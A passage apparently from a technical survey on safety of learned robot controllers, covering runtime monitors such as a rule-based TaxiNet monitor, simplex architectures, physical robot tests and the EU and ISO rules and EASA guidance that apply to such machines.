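A runtime monitor checks the robot's behaviour during operation and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It only has to check the current run, so it can work with policies too large to verify. Manganaris and colleagues describe monitors that look for known kinds of failure, for situations unlike the training data, or for problems that a large vision-language model can detect. Some also predict the next few states with a learned model of the dynamics. Most of these monitors have no precise specification, which makes them easy to apply but makes it unclear what the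 absence of an alarm guarantees.

Păsăreanu and colleagues built a monitor for TaxiNet from rules about the activity of the network's units. The rules identify patterns that tend to accompany errors of more than one metre or five degrees. About 82 per cent of the images passed the monitor. Among these, 76 per cent of headings and 66 per cent of positions were correct, compared with 70 and 62 per cent without the monitor. The calculated risk of leaving the taxiway also fell, but the monitor still accepted many wrong estimates.

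When an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of failures in a row. If the limit is ten and images fail independently, the system gives up about three times in 100 million attempts. But a dirty lens or fog could spoil all ten images.

An alarm is useful only if the robot has a safe response and enough time to carry it out. The simulated car needs 57 metres to stop from top speed, and every half second of delay adds another 15 metres. False alarms matter too. If a car processes 20 images a second, a monitor that wrongly rejects one image in 1,000 would stop it about every 50 seconds.

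In the simplex architecture, a simple, thoroughly checked controller monitors a more capable but less reliable one and provides a safe response by taking over when necessary, as in Revel. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) applies the idea to air taxis and adds a verifiable method of detecting obstacles, which is necessary because a backup controller can't avoid an obstacle that the aircraft hasn't detected.

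### Tests on physical robots

Few of the simplified or verified policies described so far have controlled a physical robot. The braking results come from a driving simulator, and Katz and colleagues' taxiing results come from a flight simulator. Dey and colleagues ran their small networks on an Arduino board, but the tasks were simulated.

The clearest exception is the wheeled Clearpath Jackal in He and colleagues' work, which passed its collision check in nearly every state but still collided in 8 per cent of trials. One possible reason is that the check covers only the next control interval, so a robot can pass it repeatedly while driving into a position where it can no longer avoid a collision.

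Monitors have made more progress on real hardware. Manganaris and colleagues cite several that worked on real tasks with one or two robot arms. An arm on a table is a favourable case because it can usually stop safely.

### What the rules require

The main European and international rules for these machines require tests and documents, and some also require explanations. None requires a mathematical proof about a learned policy.

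The EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 applies from 20 January 2027, and the older Machinery Directive remains in force until then. The new regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a network that stops learning before the robot is sold. Autonomous machines of this kind must stay within their defined task and movement space, and their safety systems must be able to record data about safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also give operators a comprehensible explanation of what it is going to do and why.

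The EU AI Act mainly requires testing and documentation. Its 2024 text classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that needs an outside assessment. The manufacturer must manage risks, test the system against metrics chosen in advance, keep technical documents and automatic logs, and make human oversight possible. Users must be able to interpret the system's output, but the Act doesn't prescribe any particular form of explanation, such as a decision tree.

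Under the 2024 text, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers should therefore check the dates in the version in force.

ISO 10218:2025 is a voluntary standard for industrial robots and the work cells around them. It requires a risk assessment, inspections and practical tests, user instructions, and reliable safety functions such as protective stops. It does not require an explanation of the learned policy, so a manufacturer can constrain the policy with conventional limits on speed and distance, much as a shield does, and focus the safety evidence on those limits.

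In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. It is not binding, but it is more demanding than the other texts. Developers should define the conditions in which the system will operate, document the data and training, and test how well the model generalises and copes with disturbances. Formal methods are one way to provide evidence of these properties. The system should also come with two kinds of explanation, one for developers and investigators and one for the people who use it in operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that failure probabilities like those they calculated for TaxiNet could help supply numerical evidence for future certification.
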